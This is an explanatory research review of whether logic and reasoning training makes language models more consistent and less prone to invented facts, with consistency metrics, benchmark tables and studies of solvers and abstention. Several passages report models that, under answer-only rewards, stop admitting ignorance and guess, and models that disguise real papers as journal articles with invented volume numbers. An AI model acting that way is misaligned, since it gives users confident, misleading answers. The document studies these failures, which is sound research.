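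For questions about real text, the gains extend beyond Qwen. Kabra and colleagues also trained Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which improved on those tests, but not when it was rewarded for format alone. Both Phi-4-mini-reasoning and the Qwen3 models had already been trained extensively on synthetic reasoning problems, so models can still benefit after such training, at least those with up to 4 billion parameters.

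## Does logic training stop models from contradicting themselves?

Logic training alone probably doesn't stop models from contradicting themselves, though few studies have tested this directly. Models trained on FLDx2 or logic puzzles have improved on benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks grade each answer separately, so they don't measure whether a model's answers contradict each other. Researchers have had more success training models specifically to be consistent, but this can make a model more consistent in one way and less consistent in another.

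### Three conditions and how to score them

Let v(A) be 1 if a model accepts the statement A, and 0 if it denies it. Cheng and colleagues distinguish several kinds of logical consistency, including these three:

- Negation consistency: v(not A) = 1 − v(A). The model must accept exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird".
- Implication consistency: if A implies B, then v(A) ≤ v(B). A model that accepts "an albatross is a bird" must also accept "an albatross is an animal".
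- Transitivity consistency: if v(A implies B) = 1 and v(B implies C) = 1, then v(A implies C) = 1. Macaw's answers about magpies broke this condition.

When a model can answer True, False or Unknown, negating a statement should swap True and False and leave Unknown unchanged. A model can therefore be consistent by answering Unknown to both a statement and its negation. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models answer Unknown even when the premises prove or disprove the statement.

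To score a set of linked questions, a researcher can count how many rules the answers break. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, use this score for implication:

score = 1 − (rules broken ÷ rules whose condition the model accepts)

Suppose the rules are that birds are animals, birds have feathers and fish have gills. A model says that an albatross is a bird and an animal, but that it has no feathers and is not a fish. Only the two rules about birds count, because the model says an albatross is a bird and not a fish. It breaks one of those two, so it scores 0.5.

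A stricter method gives a set of questions one point if the answers don't contradict each other and zero otherwise, so the albatross set would get zero. The strictest method requires every answer to be correct, so it also penalises wrong answers that are consistent with the rest.

### More accurate, yet more contradictory

Take three questions whose true answers are all yes, where the first two answers jointly imply the third. If a model answers each correctly with independent probability *p*, it gives the contradictory answers yes, yes, no with probability

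*p* × *p* × (1 − *p*) = *p*²(1 − *p*).

This is 12.5% at *p* = 0.5, rises to a maximum of 14.8% at *p* = 2/3, and falls to 8.1% at *p* = 0.9. Training that raised accuracy from 50% to 67% would therefore make the contradiction more common, because the model would accept both premises more often and have more chances to break the rule. The score above would still improve, from 0.5 to 0.67, because it counts only the cases in which the model accepts the premises. Whether training appears to reduce contradictions can depend on whether a researcher reports this score or the overall contradiction rate.

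A model that always says yes never contradicts itself on these three questions, even if its answers are wrong. Adding a negated question, such as "Does a magpie not have wings?", would expose the problem, because the model would say yes to that too. In tests by Calanzone and colleagues, LLaMA-2 70B usually gave a statement and its negation the same answer, scoring only 0.13 for negation consistency.

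### Training on rules about the world

Calanzone and colleagues took facts and rules from BeliefBank and trained models with a penalty for answers likely to break a rule. One rule might be that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let *p*₁ be the probability the model assigns to a daffodil being a flower, and *p*₂ the probability it assigns to a daffodil being mortal. The rule is broken only when the first answer is yes and the second is no, so it holds with probability 1 − *p*₁(1 − *p*₂). The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.6, the rule holds with probability 0.64 and the penalty is 0.45. Raising *p*₂ to 0.95 cuts the penalty to 0.05. Lowering *p*₁ would also cut the penalty, but would make the model more likely to answer that a daffodil is not a flower, so the team added known facts to the implication rules.

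The team first trained a version of Macaw with 770 million parameters on the rules and 796 facts about seven entities, then tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. Its implication score rose from 0.83 to 0.99, and its F1 score for facts, which balances missed truths against accepted falsehoods, rose from 0.81 to 0.96. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, without the rules, lowered the implication score to 0.72 and the F1 score to 0.03. About 90% of the facts were false, and the model had learned to call almost everything false.

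The advantage disappeared with more data. With 75% of the 1,072 training facts, ordinary fine-tuning and training with rules both gave an implication score of 0.98. Rules therefore seem most useful when a developer can supply only some of the facts.

The next experiment used LLaMA-2 7B and varied the kind of rule. In the table, "reverse implication" means reasoning from "an albatross is not an animal" to "an albatross is not a bird". Scores range from 0 to 1.

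| Training | Facts (F1) | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Facts without rules | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication rules | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After training on implication alone, the model almost never broke an implication rule, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. A model that ignored the word "not" would behave this way. So would a model that said yes to everything, but it would match the trained model's score of 0.98 on facts only if nearly all the test facts were true. Training on negation alone had the opposite effect, lowering the implication score from 0.45 to 0.14.

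These results suggest that consistency is not a single skill that any logic training would improve. Training on both kinds of rule gave the best overall result but lost some of the gain in implication. It also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary writing, from 52 to 62. Calanzone and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method does not harm fluency.

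The gains transferred unevenly to new subjects. The team trained the same model on six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower classes within them. The F1 score for facts was 0.72, compared with 0.21 for the untrained model. The score for implication rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and for negation from 0.26 to 0.42, but the score for reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Models trained on BeliefBank's implication rules, alone or with negation rules, were also more consistent on EntailmentBank, a set of multi-step science arguments. Training on negation alone did not help there.

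### Training on "not", "and" and "or"

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer correctly and then measured their consistency. Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers cannot conflict if it is right about a compound claim and each of its parts.

The claims came from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi". Each prompt contained facts related to the claim, and the model judged whether the claim was correct. A consistent model accepts "p and q" exactly when it accepts both p and q separately. Llama2-7B failed this test on the claim that Brazil takes part in artistic gymnastics and that the sport was in the 2012 Olympics. It accepted the combined claim but rejected the part about Brazil when asked about each part separately.

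Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-13B, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on claims from one knowledge graph, Freebase, and tested them on Freebase and two others, NELL and Wiki. Average accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.88 and average consistency from 0.74 to 0.88. Consistency on claims joined by "and" rose from 0.67 to 0.86 on average. On claims joined by "or", it barely changed, from about 0.86 to 0.87, and it fell for both smaller models.

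On NELL, Gemma's accuracy on "or" claims rose from 0.75 to 0.88 while its consistency fell from 0.98 to 0.87. The model may have started out accepting nearly every compound claim. If the four combinations of true and false parts were equally common, accepting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.75 on "or" and 0.25 on "and", and Gemma began at 0.75 and 0.33. Learning to reject false claims made it more accurate but gave it more chances to contradict itself.

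The gains for negation, from 0.70 to 0.89, are harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues usually negated a claim by replacing one of its entities. For example, they counted a model as inconsistent if it accepted both that a Golden Globe for directing honoured *Born on the Fourth of July* and that it honoured another film. Both claims could be true, so the test measures whether a model can tell a true claim from a false one, rather than whether it understands negation.

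The improvement partly carried over to rule types not in the training data. Llama2-13B became 3 to 16 points more consistent on claims of the forms "p or (q and r)" and "p and (q or r)". On NELL, its consistency on the second form rose from 0.75 to 0.85, but its accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Its answers to "p and q" and "q and p" agreed more often on Freebase but less often on NELL.

### Why some tests are saturated and others are not

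The models in those training studies are old and small, but newer ones still contradict themselves. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 linked sets. One set might ask about a conditional and its contrapositive ("if not B, then not A"). GPT-4.1 did best of the 18 models tested, which included the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

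How bad a 46.7% consistency rate is depends on what counts as a consistent set. If every answer must be correct, ordinary mistakes explain nearly all of the gap between 83% accuracy and 46.7% consistency. The average set has 3.9 questions, and a model with 83% accuracy and independent errors would answer all of them correctly about 49% of the time. If the answers only have to avoid contradicting each other, 46.7% is much worse than independent errors would produce.

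Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *LogiConBench* that leading models already score above 95% on older consistency tests, including BeliefBank and the fact-checking data from Ghosh and colleagues. They therefore built a harder test of 280,000 generated items. Each item has two to five statements, which the model sees together in one prompt.

Suppose the statements are "Ann is in or Ben is out", "Ann is in" and "Cara is in and Ann is out". There are eight ways to label them true or false, and five are consistent. If Ann is in, the labels must be true, true, false. If Ann is out, the second statement is false and the other two can each be true or false, depending on Ben and Cara. In one task, the model judges whether a given set of labels is consistent, and the best models score between 85% and 95%. In another, it must list every consistent set. GPT-5 gave an error-free list for 34%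 of items on average, even with worked examples, and most other models almost never did.

The two benchmarks' results are compatible because they test different things. ConsistencyBench measures conflicts between a model's answers to related queries, whereas LogiConBench tests whether a model can find conflicts among statements in the prompt. A model can be good at spotting contradictions and still produce one when its earlier answers aren't in its context. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* supports this explanation. Its tests put premises and conclusions in separate queries, and seven models accepted the premises but denied the conclusion in 17% to 58% of cases. Two simple remedies, one of which was repeating the premises in the final prompt, reduced GPT-4's rate from 18.7% to 9.1%.

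The scoring also differs. If errors were independent, a model that answers 95% of individual questions correctly would still make at least one mistake in about a fifth of four-question sets.

The 34% on LogiConBench may understate what GPT-5 can do, because some answers in the benchmark's key may be wrong. The version that Chen and colleagues submitted for review includes a worked example with the same structure as the one about Ann. Its list of consistent cases includes one in which "Ann is in" is true but "Ann is in or Ben is out" is false, and omits one that is possible. This could be a misprint.

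The labelling method is a more serious concern. As *LogiConBench* describes it, the program checks only the links along a path between statements. "Ann is in and Ben is in" and "Ann is in and Ben is out" each imply that Ann is in, so a check along the path through "Ann is in" would allow both to be true, even though they contradict each other about Ben. Running a solver on the finished items, as Juran and colleagues did for FLDx2, would show how many labels are affected.

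### Does general logic training help?

Studies that count contradictions before and after general logic training are hard to find. The FLDx2 experiments and the studies of transfer from puzzles to mathematics reported accuracy instead. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) credits puzzle training with teaching "global consistency checks", but it supports this with an average gain of 8.22% on mathematics tests, which is weak evidence about contradictions.

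There is also reason to doubt that these corpora would help much. Each FLDx2 problem has its own invented facts and a single hypothesis, so the model never has to reconcile its answers to different problems. The problems also supply their premises, unlike the questions about magpies.

The study by Ghosh and colleagues comes closest to a positive result, because it rewarded correct answers about "not", "and" and "or" rather than consistency itself. But its training and test questions had the same format and all came from knowledge graphs, so it does not show that training on deductions about hamburgers and lanterns would make a model's beliefs about birds more coherent.

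Evidence from reasoning models is less direct, since their developers trained them on much more than logic. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple questions and four reformulations of each. For example, "Is the ground wet?" became "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" Each question and its reformulations formed a family, which a model passed only if it answered all five correctly.

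| Model | Original questions correct | Families passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning off | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Here the answer to any one version determines the answers to the others, so a failed family almost always contains a real contradiction. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal, but merely telling it to think step by step raised its pass rate by only 1.4 points, which is within sampling error. o4-mini, which OpenAI built for reasoning, did best.

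Reasoning left GPT-5.4's total unchanged but had large, opposite effects on two kinds of question. With reasoning, the model passed 94% of the families about nested negations, up from 50%, but only 20% of those about "all" and "some", down from 92%. On the latter, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 as wrong. Some of those answers might be defensible. In first-order logic, "all unicorns are white" does not imply "some unicorns are white", since there may be no unicorns. If the benchmark includes such inferences, its answer key follows everyday usage, and the model was marked wrong for following formal logic, as training on formal deduction would encourage it to do.

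*Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* found that step-by-step prompting reduced contradictions in deduction but increased them in abduction. *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (2025) reports that even DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini almost never solved every problem with the same logical structure once proofs reached seven or eight steps. But this is a demanding measure of reliability, and a model that fails one of several otherwise unrelated problems has not contradicted itself.

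Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can leave contradictions even within a single response. In one example from *Weather-R1* (2026), a model trained this way on weather questions reasoned to option C and then answered A. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the answer lowered the share of such responses by 31% on weather questions and 18% on science questions. *CLARity* (2025) also found fewer inconsistencies within responses when training rewarded consistency. Both results suggest that developers get consistency by rewarding it directly rather than as a by-product of rewarding correct answers.

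A direct test of general logic training would need to account for changes in accuracy. One way is to compare the observed contradictions with the number expected from independent errors at the same accuracy, using *p*²(1 − *p*) for sets like the one about magpies. If both fell by the same amount after training, the model would only be making fewer mistakes. The training would have made its answers more consistent if the observed contradictions fell by more than the expected number did.

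### Checking answers with a solver

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its answers as it gives them. *LogicVault* translates each answer into first-order logic, stores it, and uses the solver Z3 to compare it with the model's earlier answers. It sends any conflicting statements back to the model for repair. Across six models, this reduced contradictions between queries by 78%. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) used a similar loop on 390 cases and raised consistency over whole sets of queries from 0.56 to 0.94, without losing accuracy on individual queries. ConsistencyBench's own repair method, which uses a language-inference model to find conflicts, added only 6.6 points on average.

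These gains are larger and better documented than any from general logic training, and they also apply to models that outsiders cannot retrain. But a solver checks only the formulas, so a mistranslated answer can hide a contradiction or create a false one, and FOLIO's faulty formulas show how easily translation goes wrong. The solver also can't determine which of two conflicting answers is false, and Kassner and colleagues found that it may reverse the correct one.

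Training avoids the extra work that a solver adds to each query. On BeliefBank, Calanzone and colleagues' trained Macaw scored 0.99 for implication, compared with 0.91 for the same model with the solver-based method of Mitchell and colleagues, and finished the test in about two thirds of the time. The test favoured training because its rules were of the kind the model had been trained on. A solver can check rules that a developer did not anticipate, provided someone can express the conflict as a formula, while a trained model offers no guarantee for such rules. A developer could combine the methods by training a model on the most common rules and using a solver where a contradiction would be harmful.

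## Does reasoning training reduce invented facts?

A model's answers can be consistent with one another and still be false. Training on made-up content can't correct this directly, because that content carries no information about the world. FLDx2's generator would produce the same problems if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, so training on them can't teach a model where the tower is. Morishita and colleagues accept this limit. After training, their larger model still could not answer a question about which step begins photosynthesis (the correct answer is chlorophyll capturing light).

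Reasoning training could still reduce invented facts indirectly. It might help a model infer facts from others it has learned, keep to a text it has been given, or say that it lacks an answer. Some evidence supports each effect, but the usual form of reinforcement learning makes models less likely to say they lack an answer unless developers correct for it.

### Working out facts from known ones

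One of the answers that FLDx2 training corrected concerned a sentence about a church choir singing at a church and the claim that a choir is singing at a baseball game. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered that the claim followed from the sentence. Afterwards, it answered that the two conflicted. To recognize the conflict, the model had to use its earlier knowledge that baseball games usually take place on baseball fields and that people cannot be in two places at once.

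Test scores suggest that such improvements are uncommon. OpenBookQA asks multiple-choice questions that combine an elementary science fact with common knowledge. The larger model's score rose from 41.4% to 42.8% and the smaller one's from 35.3% to 36.3%, gains small enough to be noise. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a model invents fewer facts when it writes freely.

### Keeping to a given text

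Synthetic tasks can teach a model to rely on the text it is given. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023) introduced SynTra, which tunes a model on a synthetic name-retrieval task and then transfers what it learned to realistic tasks. Hallucination rates fell across those realistic tasks. The researchers say that they do not know which properties of the synthetic task caused the reduction, and that some of the benefit is lost in the transfer.

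*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) introduces CANOE, a later method that uses reinforcement learning. GPT-4o turned simple facts into passages, each with a question and a short answer that a program can check. The 10,000 training questions cover four tasks, one of which keeps the model from answering from its own knowledge. A passage might, for instance, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so the model has to read it to answer correctly.

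These methods train reading more than deduction, but training on deduction may help too. Kabra and colleagues found that training on generated puzzles improved answers to questions about supplied passages, including passages rewritten to contradict Wikipedia. FLDx2 training also raised scores on SQuAD 2.0, from 38.5% to 40.1% for the larger model and from 30.8% to 33.5% for the smaller. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions can't be answered from the passage, but Morishita and colleagues don't report scores for these separately, so the gain may not come from the models getting better at declining to answer.

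### Accepting premises and rejecting false ones

Models reason less accurately from premises that contradict what they learned in training. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, built 1,800 problems from relations such as "all Siamese are cats", and inverted half of them to give premises such as "all cats are Siamese". They tested 11 models on these problems and on five other datasets. Average accuracy was 72% when the logic agreed with known facts and 58% when it conflicted with them, even though the prompt told the models to use only the premises.

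The gap did not widen with longer chains of reasoning, but it varied with the form of the argument and exceeded 30 points for arguments by elimination ("A or B; not A; therefore B"). The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

Training on arbitrary content should help a model stay faithful to a text, since it gives the model practice in accepting whatever the premises state. But it could also make the model more willing to build on a user's mistake, because a corpus in which every premise must be accepted never rewards rejecting a false one. If a user asks why all cats are Siamese, for example, the model needs to reject the premise.

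The two behaviours are compatible, at least when a prompt separates them. When Joishy and colleagues asked the models whether a statement was true before asking them to reason, the gap halved to 7 points and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. Developers could train models on the same two steps. Asking models questions with false premises before and after FLDx2 training would show whether the risk is real.

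### Causal reasoning and HaluEval

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that better reasoning reduces hallucination, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*. They fine-tuned four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 25,368 solutions to causal questions. In one question, whether a husband sets the alarm affects both whether his wife sets it and whether it rings. The model must determine whether his setting it makes the alarm more likely to ring, apart from his effect on his wife.

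The solution first lists the variables and which ones affect which. It then considers separately the cases where the wife does and does not set the alarm. If she does not, the chance that it rings rises from 8% to 41% when the husband sets it. If she does, the chance rises from 54% to 86%. The answer is therefore yes. DeepSeek-R1 generated the solutions, and the team kept those that reached the known answer. About 6,400 of the solutions are distinct, and the rest come from reordering their variables and links.

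The team measured hallucination with HaluEval, which pairs factual samples with hallucinated ones in question answering, dialogue and summarisation. The score is the accuracy with which a model tells them apart, in per cent:

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained on full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
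| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.6 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 45.5 | 47.0 | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.9 | 46.9 | 49.1 | 51.7 |

Training on full solutions beat the best prompting method by 0.2 to 4.9 points. The paper's headline reduction of up to 11% comes from comparing the trained Llama with a weaker prompting method, which scored 43.4%.

Guessing between "factual" and "hallucinated" would score 50% on average. With 1,500 samples, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so only the trained Llama did clearly better than guessing. HaluEval tests whether a model recognises hallucinations, and a model could improve at that while inventing as many facts as before.

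The third column of scores is the most informative. Training on answers alone raised Llama's accuracy on causal questions from 72.9% to 87.3%, but its HaluEval score was lower than with every prompting method except the weakest. Getting better at causal questions was therefore not enough to do well on HaluEval. Practice in writing out the reasoning seems to have mattered, since training on full solutions worked better for all four models, and both versions of the training included the same 10,000 general instructions.

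### What a model can lose

To prevent forgetting, Morishita and colleagues used Recall Adam, a method that penalises moving a model's parameters far from their original values. They also trained both LLaMA models without it, on the PARARULE-Plus corpus only. These are the smaller model's scores:

| Tests | Before training | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 47.9 | 43.5 | 48.1 |
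| Mathematics | 39.6 | 29.1 | 39.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, step by step | 61.9 | 47.0 | 61.8 |
| Common sense, reading and science | 60.7 | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 64.9 | 65.3 |

The larger model's average fell from 60.0 to 58.8 without protection and rose to 60.4 with it.

Morishita and colleagues attribute the damage to lost knowledge, but the smaller model's scores don't fit that explanation well. Its score on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, barely moved, while mathematics and step-by-step reasoning fell by 10 to 15 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, with a prompt that asked for steps but gave no examples, its score dropped from 36.5% to 6.3%. The model seems to have lost its tendency to work through ordinary problems more than it lost facts. The larger model's results fit the explanation better, since its average on common sense, reading and science fell by 1.8 points.

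Protection clearly matters, but nobody can tell from these runs how much FLDx2 would have damaged the models without it. The scores also don't measure how often either model invented facts in free writing.

### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning can also make models less likely to refuse unanswerable problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and then gave them problems with no answer. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know. Refusals fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in a human-written set before training and 8% afterwards.

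This happened because a correct answer earned a reward of 1, while both a wrong answer and a refusal earned 0. All the training problems had answers, so a refusal never earned a reward. Kalai and colleagues made the same argument about benchmarks. Puzzles such as Sudoku also always have a solution, so rewarding only correct answers to them should have the same effect, although Shi and colleagues trained only on mathematics.

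As a remedy, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems so that they could not be solved, and called the result SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math). In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the question is which number is missing. The numbers must run from 1 to 69, and the missing one is 7. The SUM version leaves out "beginning with 1". The numbers could now also run from 27 to 44, with 37 missing, so the problem has no single answer. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

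The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems, for which only a refusal earned the reward. Each cell in the table gives the result of ordinary training, then the result with SUM, in per cent. The last column is the mean accuracy on five tests of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, answerable maths |
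|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

The improvement extended well beyond mathematics for the three larger models, but their accuracy fell by two to four points. The smallest model needed more SUM problems, and its refusal rate rose to about 90% when these made up 30% of the data. When they made up 50%, accuracy on answerable problems fell by about ten points for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama.

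However, the factual questions come from SelfAware, a set of questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. An invented birthday is a different kind of error, because the question has an answer that the model has not learned. SUM training does not reward refusing to answer that kind of question. Suppose a model assigns a 10% chance to a problem being unanswerable, and a 30% chance to its best guess being right if there is an answer. The average reward is 0.27 for guessing and 0.10 for refusing, so training still favours guessing.

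Training could also make a model refuse questions it can answer. A model that declined every factual question would score 100% on the SelfAware questions, and all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical. Giving the trained models ordinary factual questions, including some they could answer before training, would show whether they had learned to tell which ones they can answer.

Some of the training labels are also wrong. When two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's rewrites, about 13% could still be solved or had other faults, though the two agreed only moderately with each other. Training on the solvable ones rewards a model for withholding an answer it could have worked out. Program-generated logic problems can avoid this error, because a solver can confirm that the premises leave a conclusion open.

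The tax fits a wider pattern in models from that period. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which covers papers up to June 2025, cites several studies in which reasoning models invented more facts than ordinary models or handled unanswerable questions worse. The models compared usually differed in more than their reasoning training, so the experiment by Shi and colleagues is better evidence about the cause.

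### Reasoning when the request cannot be met

Reasoning can also change which errors a model makes. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, which publishes much of its best-known work at conferences. The models had no search engine, and they could not decline to answer because they had to fill in every field. Students then looked up the 250 references that each model produced with reasoning and the 250 it produced with little or none.

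| Share of references | GPT-5.2, without → with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real, but not a journal article | 74.8% → 13.2% | 66.0% → 26.0% |
| Real, but altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% → 10.8% | 6.8% → 12.8% |
| Invented | 8.0% → 10.8% | 6.0% → 12.0% |

With reasoning, the models followed the instruction much more often, but they also altered more references. One response attributed a well-known NeurIPS paper to an IEEE journal and supplied a volume and issue number. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented paper, because a search for the title finds a real paper. The increase in inventions is statistically significant only for Gemini.

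The number of fully correct references, including conference papers, rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. Niimi recommends letting models say they cannot meet a request. The study did not test that option, so the extra errors may come from the ban on refusing as much as from the reasoning. It also compared settings of finished models rather than models before and after reasoning training.

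### Strong models that still guess

Current models vary widely in their tendency to guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When a model fails to give the correct answer, it may give a wrong answer, give a partial answer or refuse to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of these responses that are wrong answers.

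Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. In October 2026 the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and in November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*

These hallucination rates differ from the share of each model's answers that are wrong. The benchmark's net score, roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answers about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus answers more questions correctly, but about one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with one in 14 for Carbon.

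Knowing more or reasoning better evidently does not make a model abstain. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had recorded on the benchmark, but guessed more than the best models did. In its current results, Claude models have the three highest accuracy scores, while models from other companies have the three lowest hallucination rates. Even a weak model could reach a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, so a low rate is useful only alongside high accuracy.

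Developers can change the rate quickly. It fell by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Companies rarely disclose enough about training for outsiders to identify the cause, but the SUM experiment suggests that rewards for abstaining can produce changes of this size.

Benchmarks can create a similar incentive. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from Artificial Analysis assigns 10% of the firm's overall index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to a low hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest. If it guessed on the rest instead and a quarter of those guesses were right, it would gain one point on the index for accuracy and lose five for hallucination.
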